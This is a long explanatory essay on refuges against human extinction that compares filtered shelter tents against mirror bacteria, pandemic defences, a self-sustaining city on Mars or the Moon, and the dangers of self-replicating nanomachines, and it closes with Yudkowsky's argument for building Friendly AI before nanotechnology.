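Two HEPA filters, the dense fibre filters used in hospitals, would let through one in 100 million bacteria if placed one behind the other, assuming each stops 99.99%. If a shelter drew in one room volume of fresh air an hour through these filters, recirculated another through a purifier and had no leaks, its air would contain 200 million times fewer bacteria than the air outside. If just a thousandth of a room volume of outside air leaked in each hour, that factor would fall to about 2,000, so nearly all the protection depends on the fan, the door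 seals and the people who maintain them.

Patel and colleagues propose sealing a warehouse or gymnasium in this way and putting filtered tents inside it. People would wear respirators while working in the hall and take them off only in the tents, where the air would be about four trillion times cleaner than outdoors. Airlocks would connect the tents, the hall and the outside, and anyone coming in would first disinfect their suit and whatever they carried. The design is roughly that of a high-security disease laboratory, except that it keeps pathogens out rather than in. Sealed food and water would stay safe, and heat would sterilise most of the rest.

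Patel and colleagues know of no building that has been tested to this standard. They also doubt that adding filters in a row multiplies protection as much as the formula assumes, because experiments at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested that each extra filter adds less than the one before. Ulrik Horn, a co-author of the RAND report who also designs shelters, is encouraged by tests at Los Alamos in which filters in a row cut particles by a factor of a trillion on average and ten billion at worst. Both can be right, since a row of filters may work extremely well and still fall short of its theoretical maximum.

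### How clean the air has to be

Engineers measure this kind of protection in logs, where each log is a tenfold reduction. Patel and colleagues assume an average of 10,000 mirror bacteria per cubic metre of outdoor air in the first year. Someone breathing a cubic metre an hour would inhale 88 million of them that year, so it would take about 8 logs of protection to bring the number below one.

In *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, Horn aims for 14 logs of protection, which means cutting the number of bacteria people inhale by a factor of 10^14. He assumes that the outside air holds 10 million bacteria per cubic metre, the highest count recorded in dust storms, and allows only a 1% chance that even one bacterium reaches any of four people in a year. The table shows how many bacteria one person would inhale in a year at different levels of protection.

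| Outdoor bacteria per cubic metre | 5 logs | 8 logs | 14 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.00009 | almost none |
| 10,000 (RAND's first-year average) | 880 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 |
| 1,000,000 (RAND's final level) | 88,000 | 88 | 0.00009 |
| 10,000,000 (Horn's dust storm) | 880,000 | 880 | 0.0009 |

An eight-log reduction in bacteria is too little for a refuge, even by RAND's own figures. Patel and colleagues expect it to keep more than half of essential workers free of infection, but if bacteria arrive at random, an average of 0.9 inhaled per person means that about 58% of people inhale at least one. A country might survive that many infections, but a refuge for a hundred people probably would not, because the infected would live among the rest. However, this calculation assumes that one bacterium is enough to infect someone, which may be far too pessimistic.

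The outdoor concentration of mirror bacteria matters even more, but it is unknown. RAND's final level is based on mirror bacteria becoming as common in the air as all ordinary bacteria are today, which Patel and colleagues call an extreme upper bound. If Snyder-Beattie is right that there would be only traces, the concentration could be thousands of times lower, and a well-sealed house might be enough protection.

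### A tent inside a barn

From around 2021, donors and researchers worried about extinction became more interested in such shelters. Horn first launched *Fønix*, a project to build a refuge against engineered pandemics, and was encouraged by Snyder-Beattie's suggestion that somebody should pursue shelters. After more than two years of work, Horn settled on an inflatable plastic tent with an airlock and a row of filters, a much simpler design than a bunker. The tent would stand inside a garage, barn or warehouse, because a strong gust of wind can overcome the pressure inside it and push outdoor air in.

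Horn puts the materials for a six-person shelter at $46,400, or about $7,700 a person. Materials for 100 people would cost about $770,000, whereas Jebari guessed that a refuge for 150 would cost $2 billion. Horn's estimate leaves out labour, and he has started a company to sell the tents, so buyers should expect to pay more. Even at ten times the price, the shelter would be one of the cheapest refuges anyone has proposed. One objection to Horn's post was that its claim about cost-effectiveness was misleading, and he accepted that adding up materials does not show how much a shelter reduces the risk of extinction.

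Small tents have another advantage over a single large refuge. In the dust-storm case, a hundred people living behind 14 logs of protection for ten years would together inhale 0.9 bacteria on average, so at least one bacterium would more likely than not get in. Horn assumes that one is enough to kill everyone in the shelter. If the same hundred people lived in 17 separate tents, they would probably lose no more than one tent.

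### When the danger stays outside

Bacteria that live in soil and water might never go away, unlike a virus that runs out of hosts. Patel and colleagues plan for one year because they assume that drugs will start to arrive after that, provided enough essential workers are alive to make them. If everyone outside had died, no drugs would arrive, and the occupants would need a self-sustaining refuge where they could replace worn filters and fans for as long as the bacteria remained.

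Antibiotics might not allow people to leave the shelters either. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all the antibiotics made in the United States, including those for farm animals, would cover about 10% of Americans, who would have to take them every day for the rest of their lives. Crops outside might also still be dying.

Any trip outside would be risky. Under RAND's formula, someone who spends four hours a day outdoors would need a suit that cuts exposure by a factor of 14.6 million (the report gives 43.8 million, apparently by mistake). The best equipment Horn found cuts it by a factor of a little over 50,000. At RAND's first-year concentration, someone wearing it would inhale one bacterium every five hours on average. A gastight suit with its own air supply should do better, but Patel and colleagues had no measurements of how well such suits work in practice.

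Horn hopes the air might sometimes be clean enough to go out in lighter equipment, and Patel and colleagues suggest finding out whether the Arctic would have fewer bacteria. In *Last Line of Defense*, another version of his post, Horn himself writes that he thinks most of the effort should go into prevention.

### Masks, cleaner rooms and early warning

Snyder-Beattie's own plan, published in 2025 as *The four pillars*, is meant to keep society running. It combines protective equipment, clean indoor spaces, early detection and fast development of drugs and vaccines. He thinks the first three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, he attributes more than 95% of biological risk to attacks that target humans. Any such pathogen has to enter the human body, so barriers can work even against one nobody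 has foreseen.

The main equipment is a reusable rubber respirator, which costs less than $50, filters out about 99% of particles and can be stored for ten years or more. If two people both wear respirators that also filter exhaled air, their combined protection factor is 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles. The United States might need 12 to 45 million people to go out to work in an emergency, and he would stockpile 30 million respirators for under $500 million. The materials for one place in Horn's shelter cost about as much as 150 respirators.

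People have to wear them properly, and many wore masks below the nose during COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie expects people to take more care if infection means certain death. Fan-driven respirators are better equipment, but according to *Reframing Pandemic Preparedness*, no controlled trial has measured how they would affect infection rates if a whole population used them.

People also need somewhere to take their respirators off. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and a harmless disinfectant vapour used in stage fog can make indoor air safer in any pandemic, although Snyder-Beattie expects the vapour to reduce airborne pathogens only about thirtyfold in a real house, where the air keeps changing. For a saturating pathogen, he wants a guidebook that would let ordinary people convert a building in two weeks, using furnace fans and perhaps filters improvised from household insulation. The research would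 cost $5–10 million a year and aim for a reduction of 3 to 5 logs (a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold). RAND thinks a far larger reduction is necessary, so the guidebook would save most people only if outdoor concentrations turned out to be low.

Early detection means sequencing the genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs without looking for any particular germ. Patel and colleagues would sample aircraft waste at ten airports and swab 10,000 volunteers a day, for about $260 million a year. Snyder-Beattie thinks less than $100 million a year might be enough. He wants to find a new pathogen by the time 0.1% of people have caught it. If infections doubled every three days, that would leave 27 days before half the population had been infected, compared with 17 days for detection at 1%. But *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* reports large uncertainty about how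 well this sequencing performs in the real world.

| Measure | Whom it could protect | Estimated cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 30 million US workers, and others through them | under $500 million | may be too weak if the outdoor air is heavily contaminated |
| Improvised clean rooms | most households | $5–10 million a year for research | untested |
| Early detection | everyone, if governments act on it | $100–260 million a year | no use without other defences |
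| Closed borders | a state or country | lost travel and trade | silent or saturating pathogens get through |
| Sealed tents | six people each | $46,400 in materials | occupants depend on stores |

The tents are meant for a small group of survivors, while the other measures would protect whole populations. Those measures would also save lives in lesser pandemics, which are far more likely. They support one another, because people sheltering at home need workers outside to keep the power and water running, and those workers need respirators. If these measures worked together as intended, humanity would survive without any tents.

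The tents would matter if the rest of Snyder-Beattie's plan failed, most plausibly because a silent pathogen had infected nearly everyone before it was detected. Their occupants would have to be inside already, so tents in storage would not help. A hundred tents would hold 600 people and cost $4.6 million in materials, far less than the rest of the plan. Finding people willing to live in them for years with no sign of a pandemic would be much harder than paying for them. RAND's proposed six months of research, which would cost tens of millions of dollars, would need to come first because nobody yet knows whether the air inside would be clean enough.

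## A self-sustaining city on Mars or the Moon

Few people would agree to wait for years in a sealed tent, but the residents of a city on Mars would have moved there to live, so they would already be inside when a disaster struck. They would also be hard to infect, because Mars is about six months away by spacecraft and germs cannot cross space on their own.

In his 2017 paper *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, SpaceX founder Elon Musk argued that people will either stay on Earth until some event wipes them out or settle other planets. He named no particular disaster, so his argument is similar to that of Jebari, who wanted a refuge against disasters that nobody has thought of.

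A colony also has supporters who care little about extinction. In CBS News' *Extended transcript* (2019), Musk said he was excited by a future in which people travel among the stars, and he gave protection as a further reason. Boyle (2026) reports in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* that SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, already launches satellites for the company's broadband network, and that NASA intends to land astronauts on the Moon with it. Customers and taxpayers are therefore paying for much of what a colony would need, while bunkers have no similar source of revenue. This helps the backup argument, but it also lowers the marginal value of a donation, because a few million dollars from someone worried about extinction would hardly change how soon the ships fly.

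### The plan of 2017

Musk thought a self-sustaining city would need a million people. He planned for about 100 passengers per ship, so moving them all would take 10,000 trips. Earth and Mars are in position for the trip only once every 26 months, so he wanted at least 1,000 ships to wait in orbit and leave together. At full size, this fleet could carry a million people in ten departures, or about 22 years. Musk allowed 40 to 100 years from the first ship to a self-sustaining city, so he evidently expected the fleet to take decades to build up.

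He estimated that sending people to Mars with Apollo-style missions would cost about $10 billion per person. He wanted to cut this 50,000-fold to $200,000, roughly the price of an American house at the time. Reusing the whole rocket would cut the cost by a factor of 100 to 300. The rest of the reduction would come from refuelling ships in orbit, using methane as the fuel, and making it on Mars from ice and carbon dioxide so that the ships could fly home.

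Each ship would need three to five tanker flights to fill it before it left orbit. Ten thousand trips would therefore take 40,000 to 60,000 launches of ships and tankers. The lower figure is about one launch a day for a century, and the higher is about four a day for 40 years.

### The turn to the Moon

In 2017 Musk preferred Mars because the Moon is smaller, has no atmosphere, is poorer in resources and has a day that lasts 28 Earth days. On 8 February 2026 he reversed the order. Reuters' *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City* (2026) reports that SpaceX would first build a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years, and would start on a Martian city in five to seven years. He expected the Martian city to take more than 20 years. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026) quotes him explaining that ships can leave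 for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster. This makes the Moon a good place to practise, but it is still a poor place to become independent of Earth, for the reasons he gave in 2017.

Musk's target dates tend to slip. Not long before the announcement, he had promised to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and crews in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. In July 2026 he planned to land people on Mars within five years and send thousands within 10 to 12, according to *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPost. By December he was forecasting an uncrewed landing in five or six years, the Russian state broadcaster's *Musk pone fecha al aterrizaje de su gigantesca nave espacial en Marte* (2026) reports. For the Moon, he expected uncrewed landings in 2028 and saw a good chance of a crewed one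 late that year. He also hoped to have tens of thousands of people at a lunar base within a decade. *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that Musk called this number rather outrageous, given that only about a dozen people have ever been on the Moon.

On 14 November 2026, during Starship's fifteenth full-scale test, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time as it returned from orbit. It had circled the Earth 14 times in 22.5 hours and released 26 satellites. SpaceX had caught the booster, the lower stage, on three earlier flights, but an alarm made it abandon the attempt this time, and the booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). SpaceX had now recovered each stage, but never both from the same flight.

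Starship must next demonstrate refuelling in orbit, which it needs to leave Earth orbit for the Moon or Mars. SpaceX has repeatedly delayed this demonstration, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, found in October that the rocket still had major capabilities to demonstrate.

### What a kilogram costs

Musk says that Starship will dramatically lower launch costs, as CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026) reports. To do that, SpaceX has to catch the ship and then fly it again many times with little repair. Its older Falcon 9, which throws away the upper stage, had a list price of about $70 million in 2024 and carries roughly 17 tonnes to low orbit when the booster returns. A full load therefore cost about $4,000 per kilogram, not far below the $5,000 that the LessWrong post calculated in 2010.

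To reach that post's threshold of $200 per kilogram, a Starship launch carrying 100 tonnes would have to cost $20 million. At that price per launch, sending cargo to Mars would cost $800 to $1,200 per kilogram, because each ship would also need three to five tanker launches.

Musk told CBS News in 2019 that a self-sustaining city would need a million tons of cargo. Shipping it at these prices would cost about a trillion dollars, within his estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for the city. The cargo comes to about a tonne per resident, less than most cars weigh. Each resident's share of the housing, greenhouses, power plants and factories would weigh far more, so nearly all of it would have to be made from Martian rock.

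### What a city would have to make for itself

Settlers would need air, water, food and power, and enough industry to replace the equipment that supplies them. Mars probably has the ores this industry would need. *How To Industrialize Mars* reports that Robert Zubrin, a well-known advocate of settling the planet, thinks its geology is varied enough to supply many industries, but that industrial independence would take millions of people and many centuries. Until then, settlers would have to import light, valuable goods.

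Some problems would be unexpected. Nick D and Rob S mention that trees in Biosphere 2 grew too weak to hold themselves up, because trees become strong by bending in the wind and the building had none. This unforeseen problem was only a curiosity in Arizona, but a Martian city would have to solve every problem like it with the supplies it already had.

Estimates of the smallest population that could do all this range from about a hundred to a billion because researchers are asking different questions.

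**Genes.** A small group loses genetic variety as chance removes some variants in each generation. If N people have children and pair off at random, the share of the original variety left after t generations is about

(1 − 1/(2N))^t.

Over ten generations, a group with 10 parents loses 40% of its genetic variety, one with 100 loses 5% and one with 1,000 loses 0.5%. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018), Marin and Beluffi simulated a voyage to the nearest star a hundred times for each crew size. They banned all inbreeding and let people have children only between the ages of 32 and 40. The smallest crew that reliably survived was 98 people. They called this a lower limit, since the simulation left out mutation and random drift.

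**Accidents.** Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, recommends 40,000 people for a journey of only five generations. He expected at least one severe catastrophe on the way. If it killed nine people in ten, 4,000 of his travellers would remain, but only about ten of Marin and Beluffi's. *World ships* (2020), a review of very large starships, explains the gap similarly, arguing that hunter-gatherers could move on after a local disaster but people in a sealed vessel cannot. It suggests separate villages of about 1,000 people, close to the average size of early farming villages, so that a disaster in one would spare the others. A Martian settlement could use separate domes for the same purpose.

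**Hours.** Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asks whether settlers cut off from Earth would have time to do all the necessary work. His condition for survival is

Σ rᵢ / n^(αᵢ) < 0.3125 Y,

where n is the number of settlers, rᵢ is the time per year that a lone settler would spend on activity i, αᵢ measures how much of that work people save by sharing, and Y is the length of the year. The right-hand side comes to 7.5 hours per person per day, children included. If a quarter of the population cannot work, everyone else must average ten hours a day with no days off, although Salotti counts cooking and childcare as work.

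Salotti calculates a minimum of 110 people for Mars, which he calls a rough estimate. It must depend heavily on the sharing exponents, which nobody has measured for a steelworks on Mars. In a simplified case, one exponent applies to everything and a lone settler would need 200 hours of work per day. The minimum is then 109 people with an exponent of 0.7, 61 with 0.8 and 238 with 0.6. Salotti also thinks 110 might be too few on the Moon, where crops would need lamps through nights two weeks long.

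**Industry.** The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, estimated in 2010 that maintaining present-day technology takes at least 100 million people. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and even a specialty with 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year. *The True Complexity of Civilization* (2011) gives his upper bound as about a billion.

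| What has to last | People | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy gene pool, with strict rules on who has children | 98 | Marin and Beluffi |
| Enough working hours for a simple life on Mars | 110 | Salotti |
| One village of a larger starship population | about 1,000 | *World ships* |
| A healthy population after a severe catastrophe | 40,000 | Smith |
| A self-sustaining Martian city | 1 million | Musk |
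| Everything that industry makes today | 100 million to 1 billion | Stross |

Genes are the easiest of these limits to overcome, because a ship could bring frozen sperm and embryos from thousands of donors in a small freezer. Robots could ease the shortage of working hours, though Salotti gives robots, computers and vehicles a working life of only about ten years. Industry is the hardest limit to overcome. A city wouldn't need jet airliners or most of what Stross had in mind, but it would need pumps, seals, medicines and probably computer chips, each of which depends on a long chain of suppliers.

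Stockpiles could postpone the problem. If 1,000 settlers each wore out 10 kilograms of electronics and precision parts a year (an invented figure), a 50-year stock would weigh 500 tonnes, or five Starship loads. A fairly small colony could therefore become a long-lasting refuge generations before it became self-sustaining. But when the parts ran out, the settlers could not fall back on farming or hunting as Hanson's survivors would, because they would suffocate without machines.

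### Radiation, gravity and children

A city with enough people and factories would still die out if its residents could not have healthy children. *Mars Colonization*, a review of the obstacles, states that a colony can succeed only if births replace immigration from Earth as its main source of people.

The best-known critics of this idea are Kelly Weinersmith, a behavioural ecologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist. They set out to research the future of space settlements and were dismayed by how miserable it looked, according to Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*. That research became their book *A City on Mars*. In Living on Earth's *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space*, Zach Weinersmith explained that much more radiation reaches the ground on Mars than on Earth because Mars has almost no magnetic field and only about 1% as much atmosphere. Settlers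 could shield themselves with a few metres of soil, but they would then be living in a bunker, and conditions outside would be far worse than those outside a bunker in Canada after most disasters.

Gravity is harder to deal with. It is a little under 40% as strong on Mars as on Earth, and about a sixth as strong on the Moon. The Weinersmiths point out that nobody yet knows how this would affect a pregnancy or a growing child. In Next Big Idea Club's *Answers to Every Question You've Ever Wondered About Space Settlement*, they write that most of the evidence comes from astronauts who spent short periods on space stations. Those astronauts were weightless adults, and the Earth's magnetic field protected them from much of the radiation.

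Children may still be able to grow up on Mars. Its gravity, about 40% of the Earth's, may be enough, or pregnant women could live in a large rotating habitat that imitates the Earth's gravity. Scientists could learn a good deal by breeding mice for several generations in a spinning laboratory in orbit that reproduces Martian gravity, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a city. It makes sense to do this before building ships for a million people, because if the mice did badly, the settlers might be unable to raise a second generation.

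The Weinersmiths also reject the popular idea that moving people to space would relieve crowding on Earth, which the podcaster who interviewed Musk in December 2026 raised with him. The Weinersmiths reply that rockets would have to take away about 220,000 people a day just to hold the Earth's population steady. Musk's complete fleet of 1,000 ships would carry an average of about 126 a day.

### Which disasters make the distance worth having

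#### Nuclear war

Mars is out of range of today's nuclear missiles, and Nick D and Rob S think a colony would be a low-priority target. But a secret shelter on Earth is also safe from missiles if nobody aims at it, and soot in the sky wouldn't affect people who don't depend on the surface. Since even the worst nuclear winter in the 2022 simulations left enough food for more than a billion people, it is very hard to construct a scenario in which only people on Mars survive a nuclear war.

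A colony that is not yet self-sufficient might not survive a war on Earth. Salotti warns that such a war could destroy the launch industry and stop space travel for a long time. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one is 33% over 40 years, Musk's shortest estimate of the time to self-sufficiency, and 63% over 100 years, his longest. Some of those wars would leave the launch sites intact, but a sealed site on Earth still seems clearly the better protection against nuclear war, because it would be ready sooner and its people could leave once the sky cleared.

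#### A pathogen with a long incubation period

A ship on its way to Mars is a quarantine that nobody can leave early. Whether it lasts long enough depends on how long the disease stays hidden. Let L be the time from the first infection on Earth until doctors notice the disease, T the length of the trip and G the gap between departures. A ship brings the disease in unnoticed if it lands before the alarm. If the first infection comes at a random point in the launch cycle and at least one passenger on each departure catches the disease, the chance of this is

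(L − T) / G,

counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as certain. Musk's figures for travel times then give the following.

| Time until doctors notice | Moon (2-day trip, every 10 days) | Mars (6-month trip, every 26 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 30% | 0% |
| 1 month | certain | 0% |
| 1 year | certain | 23% |
| 2 years | certain | 69% |
| 8 years | certain | certain |

Engineers find the Moon attractive partly because flights there can be frequent, but frequent flights also make it hard to quarantine from diseases on Earth. Mars would be much easier to quarantine, except from infections that can stay hidden for years, such as HIV. Large fleets would increase the risk. If 100,000 passengers left at each departure and one person in 10,000 carried an infection, there would probably be about ten carriers aboard.

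The managers of a sealed site on Earth could copy the Martian timetable by changing the residents every 26 months and isolating newcomers for six months. But they could not enforce the isolation as reliably, because a frightened resident could always open the door to a relative, a temptation that distance removes on Mars. However, if the disease died out with its victims, people from the shelter could collect food and machines from empty cities, while the Martians would need a working ship and six months to reach those supplies.

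Mirror bacteria are a better argument for Mars, because they might never disappear from Earth. A shelter on Earth would then have to keep them out forever, while Mars has no bacteria outdoors to leak in. But a city on Mars would have this advantage only if it could make its own spare parts, which the shelter would also have to do.

#### Self-copying machines

A colony's distance from Earth helps most against grey goo, self-replicating machines that could consume the living world. Filters and steel doors might not stop machines that take matter apart, and Beckstead listed grey goo among the disasters that no refuge would survive. Nick D and Rob S expected shelters on Earth to survive anything that a colony would, except grey goo and a rogue AI. The machines would have no obvious way to reach Mars unless a ship carried them.

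An attacker might still send self-replicating machines to Mars deliberately. A small colony would also want machines that can build almost anything, including more of themselves, to do the work of the 100 million people in Stross's estimate. If molecular nanotechnology makes Mars independent, the settlers will have brought the same danger with them. A colony that became independent through ordinary industry would avoid this, but Zubrin estimates that it might take centuries, and a disaster involving self-replicating machines might happen first.

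### Would colonies make extinction more likely?

Some critics think a space colony would add to the danger. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Torres argued that people who spread through space would evolve into many species with their own cultures, religions and politics. Without a common authority, they would live in permanent fear of one another and often be at war, much as Thomas Hobbes imagined people would live without a government.

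In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a published reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so postbiological beings would leave it behind. This is the weaker of his arguments, because two states with no instinct for violence can still go to war if each fears that the other will strike first. His argument against the weapons Torres imagines is stronger. Destroying a galaxy by scattering its stars would require converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy and would take at least ten million years, which he calls tactically unreasonable.

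Ćirković's best point is that a message crosses the Solar System in minutes or hours, so settlers on Mars could stay in close touch with Earth. The estrangement that worries Torres would mostly affect colonies thousands or millions of light years apart. Ćirković adds that if the prospect of diverging cultures were a reason not to settle space, it would also justify rigid and repressive control over people on Earth.

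In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney raised a nearer danger, that space technology could be used as a weapon. Rockets built for passengers can also carry warheads, and a means of deflecting asteroids could be used to direct one at the Earth. A rock 100 metres across, hitting at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 60 megatons, roughly the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. An impact of that size would not threaten humanity's survival, but a larger one could. Ćirković's remarks about galaxies don't address this danger.

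The turn to the Moon could also bring conflict over land sooner. The Weinersmiths point out in Living on Earth's *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space (Cont'd)* (2026) that the Moon has few really good building sites, and a scramble for them could lead to territorial disputes. The disputes would be between states on Earth, some with nuclear weapons, and could start long before any colony could survive alone. There might also be conflict inside the settlements, because an employer that also supplied the air would have a great deal of power over its workers. Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that early settlements might resemble old company towns, mostly in bad ways.

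Defenders of colonisation can accept some of this and still argue that the benefit is larger. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb did so in 2019 in reply to Ian Stoner, who held that people should leave Mars undisturbed for science. Gottlieb argued that lowering the risk of extinction could justify the damage. His argument works only if a colony lowers the total risk, which Torres and Deudney deny.

Ćirković answers that natural disasters will eventually wipe out a species that stays on one planet. He cites a traditional estimate of 1 in 100 million per year for extinction by asteroid. At that rate, about ten such impacts would be expected over the billion years that Earth may stay habitable, so he is probably right that people must leave at some point. But the chance over the next century is one in a million, which is small compared with the dangers people create themselves, so there is plenty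 of time to settle the politics before leaving.

The more independent a colony is from Earth, the more protection it offers and the more danger it adds. A base that needs cargo every 26 months could not outlive Earth for long, and a war with Earth would cut off its supplies. A self-sufficient city could save humanity, but it could also fight Earth without losing supplies it needs. A treaty on who may move asteroids, with inspectors on Earth and in the colony, would reduce the worst of the risks Deudney describes. Governments would find it much easier to negotiate while the settlers still needed spare parts from Earth.

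## Friendly AI before nanotechnology: the argument from the order of inventions

A colony on Mars might escape runaway self-copying machines, but it could take centuries to become independent. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed building a safe superhuman AI before anyone builds the machines, and letting the AI deal with them. If he was right, funding Friendly AI research also helps protect against nanotechnology. The value of that protection depends on how dangerous the machines would be.

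### How fast the machines could spread

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how quickly self-copying machines could turn all life on Earth into copies of themselves. Living things would suit them as raw material because they contain chemical energy as well as carbon for building diamond-like parts. Freitas thought the smallest machine able to do this would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself.

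The Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, of which 23% is carbon, so the machines could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Starting from a single machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, the number of doublings n follows from

2ⁿ = (1.2 × 10¹⁵) / (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸), so n ≈ 109.

At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take three hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to double and can digest only certain foods.

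The machines would also have to travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. An attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours.

Heat is a tighter limit. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. If M is the mass the machines convert, E the heat released per kilogram and P the extra heat that the planet radiates when it is 4°C warmer, the conversion takes at least

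t = M × E / P = (5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg) / 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate monitoring would notice that much warming at once. Machines that worked faster would be hotter and easier to spot, so he concluded that defenders would have time to respond.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months may be too long. The 100 megajoules is an estimate for each kilogram of finished machine, but he applied it to all living matter, most of which would end up as waste. Counting only the finished machines shortens the time to about four and a half months. An attacker might also not care about the heat. On Freitas's figures, machines that let the Earth's surface reach the boiling point of water could make their final doubling in about 12 days. He also considered machines that would start by feeding on something other than living things.

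| Type of machine | What it feeds on | Shortest time | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass eaters | living things | 20 months with 4°C of warming | heat |
| Grey plankton | methane and carbon dioxide in the sea | not estimated | warmer water at the seabed |
| Grey dust | carbon dioxide in the air, with sunlight for power | 2 days to block out the sun | haze |
| Grey lichen | rock, with sunlight for power | 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life | odd particles in soil samples |

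Grey dust would leave the least time to react. Instruments can already detect a 1% dimming of the sun, but complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours later.

### From accidents to weapons

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of molecular nanotechnology, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident. His emphasis had changed by 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that factories could make things molecule by molecule more simply and efficiently without self-copying machines. That year he complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. Freitas also thought an accident very unlikely, because a machine that could live off the natural world would take a long and deliberate effort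 to design.

Neither point helps against someone who makes that effort. Freitas expected a clever attacker to have the machines multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying themselves and start to destroy. He calculated that about 40 grams of microscopic machines inside a human body could kill in one second by drilling through tissue, while a milligram would take some 60 years. He took this as a reason to search people's bodies for small numbers of machines before they multiplied. But machines carrying a poison such as botulinum toxin could kill with far less than a milligram.

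A factory that cannot copy itself can still make weapons. *Nanotech and AI*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, warned that the world could easily end up with nanotechnological weapons and no factories for useful goods, much as governments had turned nuclear power into bombs.

### What chemists doubt

Many chemists doubt that anyone could build such machines. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that robot arms could not assemble things atom by atom. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick for such a small space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need fingers of this kind, and that the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, already builds complicated molecules from instructions. Smalley answered that biological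 machinery works in water and cannot make most of the materials that engineers want. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be.

Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves. Smalley's objections count against a more ambitious machine, made of diamond, that can consume almost anything and copy itself every 100 seconds. Physicists have moved single atoms with microscope tips since 1989, but nobody has built a machine that can make another machine this way. Some people are still trying, including Freitas, who now runs two companies, Nanofactory Corporation and Nanofactory CBN.

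### Why a shelter would not be enough

Beckstead's view that no refuge would survive grey goo may be slightly too strong if the machines eat living things, because they would not eat their way through rock to a deep mine. Rock contains very little carbon and almost no usable energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock gives less than a millionth of a watt, while Freitas's machines would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery.

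The machines could enter a shelter through its air supply. A hundred people each breathing a cubic metre an hour use about 880,000 cubic metres a year. If each cubic metre held 500 million machines, the density Freitas calculated for grey dust at full strength, the shelter's fans would draw in 4 × 10¹⁴ machines a year. Even filters as good as those Ulrik Horn wants for his tents, which would stop all but one particle in 10¹⁴, would let about four through. One would be enough if it could copy itself using food, plastic or people. Freitas also lists rubber tyres, textiles and electrical insulation as possible raw materials, and a filter or door seal may be made of similar materials.

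A refuge that took in no outside air and had metal seals might hold out against grey goo that spread blindly. The atmosphere would remain breathable, since burning all the living matter on Earth would use up only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. But the occupants would come out to a planet with no plants, and any machines still working could consume whatever crops they sowed, so the refuge would have to be self-sustaining, probably forever. Machines built as a weapon could carry their own fuel and a drill, and their makers could direct them to the refuge.

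### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2008) argued that AI should come before nanotechnology in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the book that also contains Hanson's essay on refuges. He reasoned that speeding up a useful technology takes only some money and talent in one place, while slowing down a dangerous one takes the cooperation of most of the world, and stopping it usually takes everyone's. He concluded that people should ask what order they want inventions to arrive in, and try to influence that order where they can.

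Supporters of nanotechnology hoped to build shields before weapons. Yudkowsky thought this would be very difficult, because a weapon is usually less sophisticated than a defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox before there was a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

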